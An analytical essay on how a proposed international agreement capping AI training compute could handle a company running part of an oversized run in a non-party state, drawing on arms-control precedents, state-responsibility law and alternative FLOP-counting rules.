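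During the negotiations, the Soviet army was withdrawing from Eastern Europe and sent much of its equipment east of the Urals. The figures in the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) add up to 57,300 weapons moved between January 1989 and the day the treaty was signed.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
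| Moved beyond the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |
| of which: given to units in the east | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 |
| of which: put into storage | 8,400 | 4,700 | 16,400 |
| of which: kept for replacement and repair | none | none | 7,000 |
| Minimum to destroy or convert, under the 1991 pledge | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 |

The move reduced the number of weapons that the Soviet Union and its allies had to destroy. US officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *22 Nations Sign Pact to Slash Europe Arsenals* had put the total at 50,000 items, after once expecting 100,000. The move also reduced inspections, because the treaty based their number on how many regiments, depots and similar sites held equipment that it limited. The US had expected more than 1,900 such Soviet sites, and one official said the new data implied fewer than half that number. The US official history *From Treaty Signature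 to Ratification* describes a smaller fall, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. Chips placed in N would have the same two effects on a compute agreement that covered only its members' territory, because they would be missing from both the total and the register.

Moscow had disclosed the transfers. The chief of the Soviet General Staff described them at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, listed the equipment in a letter to the US secretary of state on 13 October. The scale still surprised other delegations when the signatories exchanged data in Vienna the day before signing. US officials told President Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 items were unaccounted for. A Soviet ambassador had made matters worse by telling colleagues that month to expect 1,600 inspectable sites.

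Even so, the Soviet Union had not broken any commitment. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, another part of the official history, says the move was legal because no state had yet signed the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* says the same, and adds that NATO considered the move contrary to the spirit of the talks.

NATO might have had a legal complaint if states had accepted draft Article 15 as the International Law Commission proposed it in 1966. The draft would have obliged states not to frustrate the object of a treaty while they were still negotiating it. The final Convention dropped that part, and the corresponding duty in Article 18 starts no earlier than signature. A government or company that expected a compute agreement could likewise move chips abroad during the talks without breaching anything. Negotiators could reduce the incentive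 to do so by having each state declare its holdings as of a date before the talks began.

On 14 June 1991 the Soviet government instead gave the other governments a political pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons by the end of 1995 (see the last row of the table). This was about a quarter of the number it had moved, and it could choose the weapons from any it held beyond the Urals. It also promised not to use the transferred equipment as a strategic reserve, or to store it in complete sets that units could quickly bring back to Europe. Other states would receive advance notice of destruction and "sufficient visible evidence" afterwards, but would have no right to inspect.

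Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general announced that his country could not afford to finish destroying the equipment on time, and argued that weather and neglect had already made it useless. The other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000, which Russia missed for tanks. It completed the destruction in June 2003, twelve years after the pledge. The result was better than nothing, but the NATO states had obtained the promise while they could still withhold ratification, and they had little comparable leverage once the treaty was in force.

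### Equipment that stayed in Europe under a new name

Another dispute in the same months concerned equipment that remained inside the treaty's area. The Soviet command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defence forces. Together these units held 933 tanks. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, so the tanks were exempt from its limits and inspections. They also argued that more than 1,700 armoured vehicles belonging to the missile forces were exempt because they were internal security equipment.

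Other governments objected much more strongly to the reassignment than to the weapons east of the Urals. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* reports that they considered the reassignment a serious breach, and the United States and many others suspended ratification over it. The discrepancy in the overall figures also threatened ratification, so the two disputes were linked in practice, and Moscow settled both on the same day.

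The settlement of the naval dispute was firmer. In the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow agreed to offset the naval equipment with equivalent reductions and to allow challenge inspections of it. It also accepted that, with stated exceptions, all land-based equipment in the area of the types the treaty limited would count, "irrespective of assignment". The statement contains a clause declaring it legally binding, which the statement on the Urals lacks.

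A company that reclassified its home share as something other than training would resemble the naval infantry case, because the compute would still be on covered territory under a doubtful label. A company that computed in N would be closer to the Urals case. The law supported the NATO governments' objection to the naval infantry label, but they could only apply political pressure over equipment kept beyond the Urals.

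### How far the comparison with the Urals goes

Because the land beyond the Urals was Soviet, Moscow could count the tanks there, order their destruction and invite foreign experts to watch without needing another state's consent. A has no such authority over a data centre in N, so even the weak remedy of 1991 might require N's agreement.

Two other differences make A's position weaker than Moscow's. The European treaty stated its boundary explicitly, but the MIRI draft states none for its limit on training runs, so A would have to infer one from the word "jurisdiction". The European boundary also served the treaty's purpose, because the negotiators wanted to prevent a surprise attack in Europe and tanks in Siberia were far from Germany. The Los Angeles Times reported a Pentagon opinion that the Soviet Union would need two years to rebuild a threatening force from the weapons it had moved.

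Distance gives no such protection from a trained model. The example model would be about 200 gigabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it from N to A in under three minutes. An agreement meant to prevent dangerous models would therefore have little reason to ignore computing just because it was done abroad. This is a good argument for reading an unclear clause broadly, but it would not override a clause that expressly counted only computing in members' territory.

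### German weapons work in Soviet Russia and the Netherlands

Germany's evasion of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles is closer to the running example because it involved other states. The treaty, imposed by the victors of the First World War, strictly limited German arms, but not all of its clauses mentioned territory. Article 171 banned the manufacture of poison gas and tanks "in Germany", along with their importation (U.S. State Department, *Armament, munitions and material*). Article 191 banned building or acquiring submarines in Germany (U.S. State Department, *Naval clauses*). Article 198 had no territorial wording and said that Germany's armed forces "must not include any military or naval air forces" (U.S. State Department, *Air clauses*).

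Soviet Russia was not a party to the Treaty of Versailles and had no obligations under it. From the mid-1920s, the German and Soviet armies ran secret bases on Soviet soil, as War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* describes. German airmen trained at Lipetsk, some 500 kilometres southeast of Moscow, and tested aircraft there. A school at Kama, near Kazan, did the same for tanks, and a site called Tomka, near Volsk, tested chemical weapons. Soviet officers trained alongside the Germans, so the Soviet Union gained military knowledge in return for hosting the bases.

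German firms also set up subsidiaries in the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. The history writer Vandenbroeck explains that such companies could take on work with civilian uses, but combat aircraft, tanks and gas needed a state willing to host the work and hide it. With the navy's support, German shipyards opened a submarine design office in The Hague in 1922, and foreign yards built submarines to its plans. One of these, built in Finland, became the model for the first submarines Germany produced when it openly resumed construction in 1935.

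Whether each activity broke the treaty depends on the clause. Lipetsk probably did, because a school for German military pilots looks like part of an air force, and Article 198 applied to Germany's armed forces wherever they were. A separate article barred Germany from sending military missions abroad. Building and testing tanks at Kama did not breach the ban on manufacture "in Germany", but Article 164 limited the weapons the German army could possess, without mentioning where. If the army owned the tanks at Kama, they arguably counted toward that limit.

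It is harder to argue that the treaty covered Tomka, because the ban on making gas applied in Germany. Article 168 allowed arms to be made only in factories whose location the Allies had approved, and its first sentence has no territorial limit. But the next sentence orders all other arms factories to close, which can only mean those in Germany, so the article as a whole is weak evidence that the treaty banned production abroad.

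The submarine office had the best legal position. Article 190 forbade Germany to construct or acquire warships beyond its permitted replacements, and the ban was not limited to German territory. But the office only drew plans, which no naval clause prohibited, and foreign navies acquired the ships. Under a compute agreement, the parallel to drawing plans is generating synthetic text.

The treaty's inspectors had no right to enter Soviet Russia. The German parliament publicly exposed the military collaboration there in December 1926, but the work continued until 1933. The historian Ian Johnson argues in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* that Germany could not have started the Second World War without it. That is a strong claim about a war with many causes. His narrower finding that almost every German tank at the outbreak of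 war drew on engineering done in the Soviet Union is more useful here. Germany needed to bring home only designs and trained people from Kama, not a fleet of tanks. A finished AI model would be at least as easy to bring back from N.

### Clauses written to apply abroad

Later negotiators addressed foreign deployment directly. If a compute agreement borrowed their clauses, the result for the running example would depend on which clause it used, mainly because some control hardware and others control conduct.

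The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) restricted defences against long-range missiles until the United States withdrew in 2002. In Article IX, each party undertook "not to transfer to other States, and not to deploy outside its national territory" the systems or components that the treaty limited. The Soviet Union therefore could not give a launcher to an ally or station one it still owned on the ally's land.

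The MIRI draft is unclear about a company that ships its own chips to its own building in N. The ban on deployment, applied to AI chips, would close this gap. If the agreement treated the company's chips as A's, A would have to prevent the shipment. The ban on transfers would cover sales, as the supply restrictions in nonproliferation regimes do. But neither ban would cover the running example, because renting a computer in N is neither a transfer nor, in the ordinary sense of the word, a deployment.

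Article III of the same treaty suggests a better approach. It prohibited each party from deploying the systems it limited except in a few listed areas. A compute agreement could ban every training run above the reporting threshold except in facilities on an agreed list. A rented data centre in N would not be on the list, so the other parties would not have to prove that A had moved any chips or meant to evade the limit. The clause would still have to bind companies as well as governments.

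New START, the 2010 treaty on US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, similarly barred each party from basing the weapons it covered "outside the national territory" (Article IV(11)). Submarines could still visit foreign ports, and bombers could be abroad temporarily if their owner notified the other side. The treaty entered into force in February 2011 and expired in February 2026. Its text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

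A version of this clause for chips would have the same problem with rental as the 1972 treaty. If the clause instead referred to any part of a covered training run, the company would breach it as soon as a node in N started work, and inspectors would not need to know the total FLOP. Drafters would probably want to permit nodes in other party states, where inspectors have access, so the boundary should be the combined territory of the parties. An exception like the one for bombers could allow A to use a foreign site if it gave notice and the host state admitted inspectors.

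Article XIII of New START would be a riskier model for a compute agreement. It prohibited transfers of the covered weapons to third parties but exempted any "patterns of cooperation" that already existed with another state when the treaty was signed. Many companies would have foreign data centres or long rental contracts before a compute agreement opened for signature. A similar exemption could protect those arrangements and would encourage other companies to sign contracts during the negotiations. A list of named exceptions with end dates would be safer.

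The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, contained a more general clause but never entered into force. In Article XII, each party undertook not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Of these clauses, this one is the closest to the running example. Its wording does not depend on who owns the equipment, so similar wording in a compute agreement could cover rented chips.

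The clause is weak because the treaty does not define circumvention. A could reply that an agreement limiting only the computing on its territory permits computing elsewhere, and that doing what the agreement permits is not circumvention. It could also point to ordinary commercial motives for computing abroad. Other parties would answer that this reading leaves the clause with almost no effect. Drafters could avoid the argument by stating that a run above the limit counts as circumvention if any part of it takes place in a non-party state, whatever the company's reasons.

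The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water also covered what its parties did outside their own territory. Its first article requires each party to prohibit, prevent and not carry out such tests at any place under its jurisdiction or control, and to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" them anywhere. The International Law Commission used this treaty as its obvious example of duties meant to bind all parties all the time, and observed that a party could not contract out of them through a later agreement. On that reasoning, a party to a compute agreement could not defend a training run in a state outside it by producing a hosting agreement between the two governments.

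In a compute agreement, the paragraph on participation would bar A's government from directing or funding a run in N, or helping N with its own project, and no one would have to calculate which state performed which FLOP. It is less clear that the paragraph would cover a private company whose government had merely failed to stop it. The paragraph binds the state, and the state's duty to prevent other people's tests is in a separate paragraph, which is limited to places under its jurisdiction or control. This hardly mattered in 1963, because governments carried out the nuclear tests. But companies carry out most large training runs, so "anywhere" would be sure to cover the example only if the company's conduct counted as A's, or if the text also obliged A to control its companies abroad.

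## When does a company's training run abroad count as the act of its home state?

A treaty on training compute would bind states, so a private company could not breach it. To hold A responsible for the run in the example, the other parties could argue that the company's conduct was legally A's own, which lawyers call attribution. Or they could argue that A broke a separate duty to control its companies.

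The general rules on attribution are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states without their signing anything. The rules relevant here apply wherever the conduct took place. A compute agreement could replace these default rules with its own.

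### Whose acts count as the state's

Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armies, courts, provincial governments and public agencies of every rank, even when their activity is commercial. A state's own law usually shows which bodies are its organs, but the state cannot avoid responsibility by denying that status to a body that in fact acts as one.

Under Article 7, an organ's official conduct counts as the state's even if the organ disobeyed orders. In 1914 two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their position and the means that came with it. If the director of one of A's government laboratories ignored a cabinet order to stay under 10²⁴ FLOP, A would still be in breach.

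Article 5 extends attribution to the acts of bodies outside the government that exercise governmental authority under domestic law, such as a private firm that guards prisoners, but only when they are using that authority. When a railway company has police powers, for example, its policing is the state's act but its ticket sales are not. Training a model is closer to selling tickets, and a licence to train would not change this, because Article 5 requires a law that grants public authority, and permission under general regulations is not enough. If A appointed a company to keep its register of chips, the company's decisions about registration would be A's acts, but its own training runs would not.

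Most disputes about private actors depend on Article 8, which covers people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that the other states complain about. Even full state ownership of a company does not prove control. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its national oil company, because nobody had shown that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure.

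Finally, a state can become responsible for private conduct after the event if it "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own (Article 11). The militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not acting for Iran when they did so. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, and other Iranian authorities complied. From that point the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, treated the occupation as an act of Iran. Approval alone is not usually enough. The adoption must be clear, and a state may adopt only part of the conduct.

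### How much control is enough

The leading case on control is the ICJ's *Case concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua wanted the court to treat everything done by the contras, rebels who fought its government in the 1980s with American money, weapons and training, as the conduct of the United States. The judges refused, finding no clear evidence that the United States controlled the contras so completely that they acted on its behalf. To hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

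The court did hold the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, and for attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations by Latin American operatives whom US agents had paid and instructed. The contras depended more heavily on the United States than the operatives did, but US agents had helped to plan and direct the operatives' attacks.

In 1999 another court adopted a looser test. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was tried before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia for crimes committed in 1992. Some of the charges applied only if the war was international, so the appeal judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army had been fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. They held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Yugoslavia had ordered each operation. Yugoslavia met this test because it had financed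 and equipped the army and helped plan and supervise its operations. The judges still required specific instructions for individuals and loosely organised groups.

The ICJ returned to the question in a case Bosnia brought in 1993, accusing Serbia of genocide. The case later included the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. Serbia had armed those forces and paid many of their officers. But the court found that they had kept some real independence, and that nobody had proved that Serbia ordered or directed the killings. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the court held that the genocide was not Serbia's act. It also rejected overall control as a general test of attribution, because that test would make states responsible for conduct too loosely connected to them.

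The ICJ's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented from the decision (ICJ, 2007). He thought the effective control test unsuitable where a state and an armed group share a criminal purpose. A government and an AI company may also share a purpose, such as keeping ahead of foreign rivals. But his argument concerned international crimes, and an oversized training run would only breach a treaty, so a court would probably apply the stricter effective control test from the Nicaragua case.

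### Three versions of the example

Suppose first that a government laboratory in A directs the run. The laboratory is an organ of A, so the run is A's act. The other parties need only show that the laboratory is a state organ, using the law that created it, its budget and the officials it reports to. They do not need evidence that ministers ordered the run or knew about the computers in N.

Neither N's consent to the work nor its being outside the agreement would relieve A of responsibility. In the 1970s Swiss officers controlled immigration in Liechtenstein with its consent. Liechtenstein had not yet joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so if the officers' conduct had been Liechtenstein's alone, no state could have breached the Convention. The European Commission of Human Rights let a case against Switzerland proceed because the officers were exercising Swiss public authority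 under Swiss law. If A's government laboratory rented computers in N, it would be in much the same position as those officers.

In the second version, A's defence ministry pays a company to train the model. Payment alone doesn't make the run A's act, since the contras were paid too. The ministry must have instructed the company to carry out the run, or directed or controlled it, and whether it did could depend on the contract's wording. If the contract specifies the model size and the amount of training text in the example, the ministry has ordered a run over the limit, even if the contract never mentions FLOP or N. If the contract asks only for a certain score on a set of tests, the company might have met it with a smaller run, and the choice to exceed the limit looks like the company's own.

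The ministry could reply that it ordered the run but not the use of computers in N. This defence is weak because Article 8 covers conduct that is an integral part of an operation the state directed. The computers in N are clearly part of the run, since every merge uses their work.

A contract that expressly forbade the company to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP would protect A better. A state that gives a private company lawful instructions is generally not responsible if the company carries them out unlawfully. But if the ministry also controlled the run from day to day, A could not avoid responsibility by showing that the company had disobeyed. The most useful evidence would therefore be the contract's technical annexes, the minutes of any steering committee, and records of who approved the model's size, the training schedule and each payment.

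In the third version, which is the running example, the company acts for itself. Even if A gave it tax relief, cheap electricity and public praise, and knew about the site in N, that would not make the run A's act. The other parties would need evidence that A privately instructed the company to train the model or to move work abroad. Governments rarely put such instructions in writing, and an ambitious company may act without them.

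A might still adopt the run later. If A's government took over the model, declared the project a national programme and defended the way the company had trained it, the other parties could argue that A had made the run its own. They could argue this even if the company had broken no law, because under Article 11 the court would judge the conduct by A's obligations. Buying access to the finished model or congratulating the company would not be enough.

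| Who directs the run | Main rule | Evidence that would make it A's act |
|---|---|---|
| A government laboratory | Articles 4 and 7 | The laboratory's legal status, or its real place in the government |
| A company under a state contract | Article 8 | Instructions that required a run of this size, or state control of the run itself |
| A company acting for itself | Article 8 or 11 | A private instruction, or a clear later adoption of the run by the government |

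Under these rules, a home state would be safest from attribution if it created good conditions for its companies, asked few questions and gave no orders. Attribution alone would therefore do little about what is probably the most common case, a company acting on its own behalf.

### Why the rules on helping another state do not fill the gap

Articles 16 to 18 make a state responsible for its part in another state's wrongful act. Article 16 covers a state that knowingly aids or assists the other, Article 17 one that directs and controls it, and Article 18 one that coerces it. At first sight, these rules seem to fit A and N.

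All three fail because each requires a wrongful act by the second state, or an act that would have been wrongful without the coercion. N is not a party to the agreement, so it does nothing wrong by hosting the computers, or even by carrying out an enormous training run itself. A therefore cannot be responsible for helping N commit a wrong. Nor can the other parties use Article 16 against N for helping A break the agreement. An assisting state is responsible under that article only if the act would also have been wrongful had it done the act itself, and N is free to train models of any size.

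The result would change if N, the host state, had joined the agreement, because the same limit would bind both states. It could also change if N had another obligation, such as one imposed by a binding decision of the UN Security Council. Otherwise the other parties must find a duty that A itself has broken.

Courts have found such duties where a treaty imposed them. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain would breach the European Convention if it extradited a man named Soering to the United States, where he risked years on death row. The breach would have been Britain's own decision to send him there, since the United States was not a party to the Convention and could not breach it.

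A compute agreement could create a similar duty by forbidding assistance. The best model is Article I of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a party must never assist "anyone" to engage in any activity "prohibited to a State Party". The second phrase makes the test whether a party may do the activity, even if the person or state receiving the help has not accepted the ban. A similar clause for compute would forbid A to provide chips, staff, code or money for a run over the limit in N, even if N's government directed the run. The MIRI draft has a duty not to assist, but it covers only banned research and would need one more sentence to cover training runs.

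This clause would bind A's government. To cover help from A's companies, the agreement would also have to oblige A to control them.

### Answering for a failure to control companies

Serbia lost part of Bosnia's case on this kind of duty. The ICJ held that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, according to the press release issued with the judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007). The killings took place in another country and were not Serbia's acts, but Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew there was a serious risk and did nothing to stop the killings.

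The duty came from the Genocide Convention, and general international law has no equivalent for training runs. The judges also awarded no compensation, because they could not establish that action by Serbia would have averted the massacre. States that want A to restrain its companies abroad will have to write the duty into the agreement, and they can borrow some wording from arms control treaties.

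Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids states to do, including by passing criminal laws. It must also not permit such activity in any place under its control. Article VII(1)(c) requires it to extend those criminal laws to prohibited activity "undertaken anywhere" by natural persons who have its nationality. Article III of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, similarly requires each party to prohibit its nationals from taking part in a nuclear explosion anywhere, but does not mention criminal law.

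Both clauses have a gap that would matter more for AI than for chemical weapons. "Natural persons" means human beings, so the duty to legislate for conduct anywhere does not extend to companies. In the running example, the company designs the model and runs the merging program in A, and the first step, which covers companies, should apply to that work. If the company moved all of that work to N, A would have to act against individual engineers. It could prosecute the engineers who are its citizens but would have no duty concerning their foreign colleagues or the company. Drafters of a compute agreement should write "natural and legal persons" in all three steps.

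### What a duty to ensure requires

The law of the sea shows how a duty to control companies works in practice. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets private companies mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors them. Nauru, a small Pacific state, had sponsored a mining company and worried that it could face claims larger than it could pay. Its concern led the International Seabed Authority, which administers that seabed, to ask for an advisory opinion. The answer came in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). (ITLOS is the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, and "the Area" is the seabed beyond national waters.)

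Sponsoring states have a "responsibility to ensure" that their companies follow the rules. The judges read this as a duty of due diligence, meaning that a state must make its best efforts to secure compliance but does not guarantee it. They thought it would be unreasonable to blame a state for every violation by a company, but unsatisfactory to excuse the state merely because private conduct is not its own. The state is therefore responsible for its own failure to supervise, but the company's violation does not count as the state's act.

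A state's best efforts must include laws, regulations and administrative measures, and a contract with the company is not a substitute. The standard rises with the danger of the activity and with new knowledge, so measures that were once adequate may become inadequate. ITLOS added that a state would fail in its duty if it ignored plausible signs of risk because the science was uncertain. This would matter for AI, whose risks are also uncertain.

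In the running example, a duty to ensure would require A to pass a law limiting the total size of any run its companies direct, wherever the computers are. A would also have to make companies declare their foreign sites, give officials the power to check the records, and set penalties large enough to deter violations. The other parties would ask what A knew or should have known, what powers it had, and whether it used them, and would no longer have to prove that A ordered the run. Without such a law, A would be in breach even if it did not know about the run.

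A would still have met this duty if it had a sound system and the company deceived it. The run would then have taken place without any state breaking the agreement. ITLOS recognised a similar gap in compensation for damage to the seabed and suggested a trust fund to cover it. Money would be a poor remedy for the training of a dangerous model, so the agreement should at least require A to halt the run once it finds out and to secure or delete the weights.

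Negotiators could also go further and make A responsible for the company's conduct itself. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. It also requires states to authorise and continually supervise private activities. A similar clause for compute would remove the need to apply the control tests to private companies. Governments accepted the space rule when few private companies were active there, and they might resist such a rule now for an industry with many large companies.

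The ICJ applied due diligence to private companies again on 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion was unanimous, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that private emissions are not the state's conduct, but that a state may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence in regulating them. *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, likewise concludes that inadequate regulation of private actors may breach a state's obligations.

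This makes it harder for A to argue that a private company's conduct is not its responsibility. But the climate opinion rested on existing treaties and customary environmental law, and there is no such law on training compute. The opinion is also not binding, and it concerned emitters under a state's jurisdiction, so its application to companies abroad is open to argument. It gave fairly little detail about what regulation must contain. Three weeks earlier, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had listed concrete measures, including laws that require companies to conduct their own due diligence.

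### Subsidiaries and companies that move

The company in the example could set up a subsidiary in N to rent the computers and sign the contracts. International law generally treats a company as a national of the state where it is incorporated and as separate from its owners. The subsidiary would therefore be a national of N, and a duty that covered only A's nationals would not apply to it. The other parties could ask a court to disregard the subsidiary's separate status if it existed only to evade the duty, but this exception is narrow and would be hard to apply to a subsidiary with its own staff, customers and data centre.

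But the parent company is still in A and makes its decisions there. If the parent designs the model and runs the merging program, A can forbid it to direct the run without regulating the subsidiary. The case is harder if the subsidiary also does the design and merging, and the parent only supplies money and receives the model.

Seabed law ties a mining company to a state through nationality and effective control. If a company is a national of one state but another state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. ITLOS held that when both sponsors are liable for damage, each is generally liable for all of it. A compute agreement could make A responsible for companies that its nationals control. N could not become a second responsible state without joining, but A would remain responsible for its part.

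Companies could also move their headquarters. In the seabed opinion, the judges warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", where firms from rich countries might register to get lighter controls. They therefore held rich and poor states to the same general standard. A shared standard works only among parties to a treaty, and the most attractive destination for an AI company would be a state outside the compute agreement.

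If the company changed only its registration and its managers stayed in A, a test based on control or place of management would still cover it. If the managers, engineers and owners all left, the run would become a non-party project, and A would have no company to regulate. A clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention would still apply to emigrants who kept A's nationality. This is a strong measure because it would make ordinary employment in N a crime for some of N's residents, though they could escape it by changing nationality.

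It is better to act before the company leaves. The agreement could require A's approval for the export of model weights and training code, and could keep a company under A's supervision for a fixed period after it moves. That period would have to be long enough to cover a training run the company had already planned.

### Does this intrude on the host state?

N could object that A has no right to regulate computers in N's territory. N chose not to join the agreement, its law permits the work, and its data centres would lose customers. If many parties passed laws like A's, N might be bound in practice by a treaty it had rejected.

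The answer depends on the difference between making law and enforcing it. A state may make laws for its own nationals abroad, as many states do for bribery and sexual offences against children. It may not send police or inspectors into another country without permission, a rule that the ICJ's predecessor stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A can fine the company at home, withdraw its licence and order it to shut down the merging program without sending an official into N. N keeps every right it had and may go on hosting training runs for anyone willing to use its computers, but it has no right to the business of A's companies.

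The objection is stronger for subsidiaries. In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments protested that this violated international law, and a Dutch court ordered an American-owned Dutch company to honour its contract despite the ban. The United States lifted the restrictions that November. N's courts could likewise order a subsidiary in N to honour its contracts despite a ban by A, and N could pass a law forbidding local companies to obey A.

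Drafters could avoid most of that conflict by placing the duty on the parent company. A would punish the parent for directing or paying for an oversized run but would not give orders to the subsidiary. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty both require states to extend their laws abroad "in conformity with international law", which leaves room for such limits. A compute agreement should keep that phrase but specify what A must do about a parent company. Otherwise, A could cite N's objections as a reason to do nothing.

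## Is the party state charged with the whole run or only with the part on its territory?

Even if A is responsible for its company, the agreement must still specify how many FLOP A is responsible for. The counting rule depends on what kind of limit the agreement sets.

### A cap on each run and a national budget

Under a cap per run, a run is unlawful once its total compute exceeds the cap, regardless of who performed each part. The example run totals 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it exceeds the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. This does not settle which party states broke their promise by conducting or permitting the run.

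If the agreement instead divided a run's total compute among states and compared each state's part with the cap, a run could exceed the cap even if every state joined. Three party states could each compute 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the same run, and all three would comply.

Under a national budget, by contrast, State A might receive 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year to use on as many runs as it likes. A run of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be lawful if enough of the budget remained, and the question would be how much to deduct from each state's budget. Dividing a run between states makes sense here, but the parts must add up to the whole. Otherwise the budgets will allow more computing than they state, if the rule charges nobody for some of it, or less, if the rule charges two states for the same computing.

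An agreement could use both limits, since a cap restrains the most capable model and a budget restrains the total amount of training.

### Four counting rules

The table applies four possible rules to the running example. The third row assumes that the site in N belongs to a joint venture in which A's company holds 75 per cent. The fourth assumes that A's company directs the run jointly with a company in B, another party state. All figures are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

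| Counting rule | Charged to A | Result under a cap of 1.0 | Charged to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| By territory | 0.8 | A complies | 1.6 |
| By direction | 2.4 | A is in breach | 0 |
| By share of ownership or control | 0.8 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 2.0 | A is in breach | 0.4 |
| Joint responsibility with B | 2.4, and 2.4 to B | A and B are both in breach | 0 |

Counting by territory charges each party with the operations that chips on its territory perform. Inspectors can check the figure at sites they already visit, and if every state were a party, the rule would count each operation exactly once. With N outside the agreement, companies have an incentive to move compute there, because every FLOP they move goes uncounted. If A's budget were 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, its companies could direct six runs like the example within it. The rule would deduct 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the six runs, but they would use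 14.4 × 10²⁴, almost three times the budget.

Counting by direction charges A with every operation in the runs that its government or companies direct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the California law likewise covers a developer that only initiated the training. Under this rule, a company in A gains nothing by moving chips to N, so it would try to move the direction there instead, or appear to. It could appoint a project leader in N while the engineers who choose the text and run the merging program stay in A. A definition of direction based on who makes those decisions and who receives the weights would be harder to evade than one based on job titles.

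A pure direction rule also does not cover a case that the territorial rule covers. If a company from N rents chips in A for part of an oversized run, no party is charged, because the run is directed from outside the agreement. Drafters would also need a rule that forbids parties to host any part of a run above the cap, whoever directs it.

Counting by share is easy to game, though it looks fair for a joint venture. If s is the company's share of the foreign site, A stays within the cap as long as 0.8 + 1.6s is no more than 1.0, in units of 10²⁴. The company can therefore hold a stake of up to 12.5 per cent, and a contract could still give it control of every important decision. The rule also has to specify what the share measures. In the original example, the company rents its computers in N, so it owns the whole model but none of the chips there. Charging by ownership of the chips gives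 0.8 × 10²⁴, while charging by control of the work gives 2.4 × 10²⁴. Any such division is misleading under a cap, because a partner with a 75 per cent stake normally receives the whole model.

Joint responsibility makes A and B each answer for the full 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a cap, counting the run twice does not matter, since each state took part in one unlawful run. Joint responsibility also gives both governments a reason to check what their companies' partners are doing. Under national budgets, charging both in full would deduct 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used half that much. The two states should deduct the total once, divided as they agree or else equally, at 1.2 × 10²⁴ each. A state with unused budget might then claim a share of a run in which it had no real part. That would amount to trading allowances, which the parties could permit openly under a budget but should never allow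 under a cap.

### Shared liability for space launches

Space law has dealt with a similar division of work, because one state may own a satellite that another launches from the territory of a third. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) makes every "launching State" liable for the damage a space object causes. Article I(c) defines a launching state as one that "launches or procures the launching" of the object, or one whose territory or facility is used for the launch.

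A single launch can therefore have four liable states, or more if several share a role (Pedrazzi 2008, *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*). Pedrazzi's example of a state that procures a launch is one that owns a satellite and pays another state to put it into orbit. A would be in much the same position if its government paid for computing in N.

The launching states are jointly and severally liable, so the injured state may demand full compensation from any one of them. Suppose A buys a launch from B, and the satellite later does $90 million of damage on the ground in a third state. That state may collect all $90 million from A, which can then claim a contribution from B under Article V. A and B may have agreed beforehand how to share the cost, but their agreement cannot reduce what the injured state may claim from either.

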